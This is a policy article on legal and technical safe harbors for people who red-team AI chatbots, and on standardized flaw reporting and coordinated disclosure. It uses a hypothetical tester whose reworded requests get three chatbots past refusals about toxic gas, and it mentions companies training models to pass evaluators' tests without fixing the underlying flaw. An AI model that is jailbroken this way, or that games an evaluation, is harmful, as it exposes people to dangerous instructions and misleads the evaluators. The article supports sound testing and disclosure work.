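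The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice protects only evaluators the company has selected, but unlike Longpre's draft, it bars the company from training its models on the evaluators' tests without their permission. This makes it harder to teach a model to pass a particular test without fixing the underlying flaw.

| Protection | Who has to comply | What it covers | What remains exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
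| Longpre's legal safe harbor | Companies that adopt it | Lawsuits over testing any behavior the usage policy forbids | Account closures, prosecution, lawsuits by others |
| Longpre's technical safe harbor | Companies that adopt it | Account closures, with an appeal | Testers without a recognized institution, if the company uses preregistration |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | HackerOne customers that choose it | Lawsuits over testing the company's own AI systems | Prosecution, rented models, probably account closures |
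| Klyman's proposal to Congress | AI platforms named in the law | Legal action over research on generative AI | Depends on wording that nobody has drafted |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Legal and technical retaliation | Evaluators the company didn't select, prosecution |

Dana, the hypothetical tester, would benefit most from a company that adopted both of the promises Longpre proposes. She could then jailbreak its chatbot without fearing that the company would sue her, and she could appeal if it closed her account.

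### Could criminals pretend to be researchers?

Protection under a legal safe harbor depends on how a person behaved, so a criminal would gain little by claiming to be doing research. Somebody who used a jailbreak to attack a hospital would have broken the conditions and could still face a lawsuit or prosecution.

A technical safe harbor is riskier because the company has to decide what to do about a suspicious account before it knows how the person will use the answers. An attacker with a stolen university login might get a few extra days of access while staff checked the preregistration form. How much harm they could do would depend on the company's other defenses, such as its classifiers, which the draft wording doesn't require it to turn off for researchers.

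Safety testing can add risk, because a test can cause an accident or reveal a flaw that would probably have stayed hidden. Foreign adversaries would find some flaws on their own, but outsiders rarely rediscovered the secret software flaws that Ablon and Bogart studied. Klyman and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that testing adds no risk because adversaries would find the flaws anyway. Their better argument is that a safe harbor protects only people who follow strict rules.

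### Promises that companies can withdraw

An AI company could drop a voluntary safe harbor whenever it no longer wanted to keep it, for example after an embarrassing study. Twitter had a program in 2021 that gave researchers special access to its data, and later shut it down. A company that has adopted HackerOne's safe harbor has to ask HackerOne to switch it off, which is a small obstacle.

HackerOne's rule against retroactive withdrawal protects tests a researcher has already done, but not the rest of an unfinished study. Someone who began a year of monthly chatbot tests in January could lose protection for new tests in July. If they kept a dated copy of the company's promise, a US court might enforce it for the tests they ran while relying on it, but they would need to pay a lawyer to find out whether it would.

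### What a company can't waive

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company's legal safe harbor protects testers from civil lawsuits, not criminal charges. But a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on access without authorization, so a company that authorizes a test removes much of the basis for a charge. A company can also promise not to call the police. GitHub, for example, says it won't notify law enforcement about accidental or good-faith violations of its bug bounty policy.

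Other tests would be illegal even with the AI developer's permission. Dana could not legally generate sexual images of children, or use an AI agent to break into another company's website without the owner's consent. Longpre's team therefore wants governments to write clear rules for testing whether models produce illegal content and, where appropriate, to create their own safe harbors.

### Whether preregistration deters critics

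Someone who plans to embarrass a company may not want to warn it in advance. If an investigator registered a study of voting answers in Arizona, the company could correct only its Arizona answers before the test. The study would make the company's answers look better than the ones most voters were getting. Registration would also require testers like Pliny to give up their anonymity.

An outside body could hold the forms sealed and open one only after the company had flagged the account, so the company would learn about a study only if it was about to interfere with the work. Letting universities approve researchers would also give some privacy, because the company would see the university's key instead of the researcher's plans. But a university that has to answer for misuse might turn down risky projects. Longpre and colleagues warn that companies might accept only a few partners and leave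 out the more critical ones.

### Do safe harbors lead to more reports?

Researchers' accounts of their fears don't show how many more flaws people would report if companies promised not to sue. Longpre's team called for more empirical research on its proposal's effects.

The US Defense Department's experience is encouraging. In November 2016, it published a policy telling outsiders how to report flaws in its public websites and promising not to take legal action against those who followed the rules. By March 2024, it had received 50,000 reports, though that total doesn't show how many were useful. The policy also gave people somewhere to send their reports, which may have mattered more than the legal promise.

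Studies of bug hunters suggest that legal protection may not be their main concern once they have joined a program. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul et al., 2023) asked 159 hunters to rate what mattered to them. Money and the chance to learn were the most important benefits, scope was the main feature that distinguished one program from another, and poor communication was the biggest problem. But the survey covered only hunters who were already taking part, so it left out the people a safe harbor is meant to reach, those too afraid of a lawsuit to join.

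HackerOne could produce better evidence, because it knows when each program adopts the AI safe harbor and how many valid reports the program gets. Suppose adopters go from 20 valid reports a year to 30, while similar programs without the safe harbor go from 20 to 26. The safe harbor would account for about four of the ten extra reports if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. But companies that choose a safe harbor may also answer emails faster, which could itself bring in more reports. HackerOne could address this by inviting a random selection of its customers to adopt the safe harbor first, then comparing everyone it invited with everyone it didn't. To learn whether reports also got better, it could measure the share that were valid and count how many came from first-time reporters.

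### A standard report for AI flaws

Testers who are safe from lawsuits still need somewhere to send their findings. Longpre and Appel summarize a 2025 proposal for handling these reports by 34 authors, some of whom work at Google, Microsoft and HackerOne. Under the proposal, testers would use a standard report, companies would set up programs that accept all kinds of flaws, and a new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to every company affected.

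Many companies offer only an email address for reporting flaws. The proposal asks for an online system where testers can report anonymously, answer questions and follow the fix's progress. The program should accept safety problems as well as security ones. Companies should also promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a tester broke the rules, so that testers would not have to prove their good intentions.

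Suppose Dana finds that a certain way of wording requests gets a chatbot made by Alder, an invented company, to give dangerous instructions for mixing cleaning products. The wording also works on chatbots made by Birch and Cedar. She could fill in the report like this:

| What the report asks for | Dana's answer |
| --- | --- |
| System and time | The three chatbots and their versions, tested on March 2 and 3 |
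| Description of the flaw | Reworded requests get past refusals about toxic gas |
| How to reproduce it | The exact wording, in confidence |
| How often it happens | Alder 40 of 50 tries, Birch 20 of 50, Cedar 5 of 50; plain requests never worked |
| Policy it violates | Each company's ban on instructions for dangerous substances |
| Tags for setting priorities | Physical harm, several companies affected |

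The success rates help the companies as well as readers. Without them, Cedar's staff might close the report after five failed tries.

### From report to fix

Dana sends the report to the center on March 4. Its staff confirm that the wording works and alert Alder, Birch and Cedar the same day. They also know that a homework app for teenagers runs on Cedar's model, which Dana could not have found out, so they alert the app's maker too. They plan to publish on June 2, 90 days after Dana's report.

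Within ten days, Alder trains its classifier to block the wording. It doesn't announce the fix, because doing so could prompt attackers to try the same trick on the other chatbots. Birch takes five weeks. Cedar fixes its own chatbot in April, but the homework app still uses an older version of the model. In late May, the app's maker asks for two more weeks, and the center agrees because most of the users are children.

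On June 16, the center publishes a summary that leaves out the wording. Dana then tries the wording 50 times on each product, and it fails every time. This is good evidence of improvement but doesn't prove that the flaw is gone, because wording that still works occasionally could fail 50 times by chance.

Without a center, Dana might have written only to Alder, and the app's maker would probably never have heard about the flaw. But the center couldn't have forced anyone to fix it, and its only real leverage was the publication date. Sharing the wording with four companies also made a leak more likely, and the center's own files would be a tempting target for thieves.

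### Whether such a body exists

In July 2026, the US government opened Gold Eagle, which seems similar. An executive order signed on June 2 had told federal agencies to create this "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". According to the White House (2026), it has begun to collect cybersecurity vulnerabilities from many industries, decide which are most urgent and coordinate the response.

Gold Eagle uses AI to help find and fix flaws in software. The White House announcement doesn't mention flaws in how AI models behave, such as jailbreaks or false answers. If Dana found a flaw in the software that runs Alder's website, Gold Eagle might be the right place to report it, but there is no sign that it would take her report about toxic gas.

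Its design also differs from the proposed center's. The order doesn't say how a flaw should get from the person who finds it to the people who can fix it, as *Policy Pulse* pointed out in June. Gold Eagle is housed in the Treasury Department (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that it mainly coordinates fixes and doesn't order companies to make them, and that the administration hadn't explained how it would protect sensitive data. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to fix first.

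A second federal body might be better suited to handling AI flaws. Briefly's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes a planned center in the Department of Homeland Security that would share AI vulnerabilities and incident reports. At the time, the center existed only as a "pre-decisional memo" and had no launch date.

The closest working example is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports of software flaws from finders to companies since 1988. In April 2025, it published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. So an existing organization can coordinate jailbreak reports across competing companies, at least occasionally. But the center specializes in security, so a report that chatbots give worse answers to voting questions in Spanish would be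 an odd fit.

A central body can also become a bottleneck. *Policy Pulse* describes an inspector general's report on the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws. The database's severity scores matched those of independent assessors only 12% of the time, and its backlog had grown from about 13,000 entries to more than 27,000.

Passing on reports faster also doesn't help if nobody has time to act on them. By May 22, Anthropic had used Mythos to report 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, who had patched 75. Some of those reports were probably recent, but maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down. A center for AI flaws could at least reduce duplication. If 200 people found Dana's jailbreak, Alder, Birch and Cedar would each have one report to read instead of 200.
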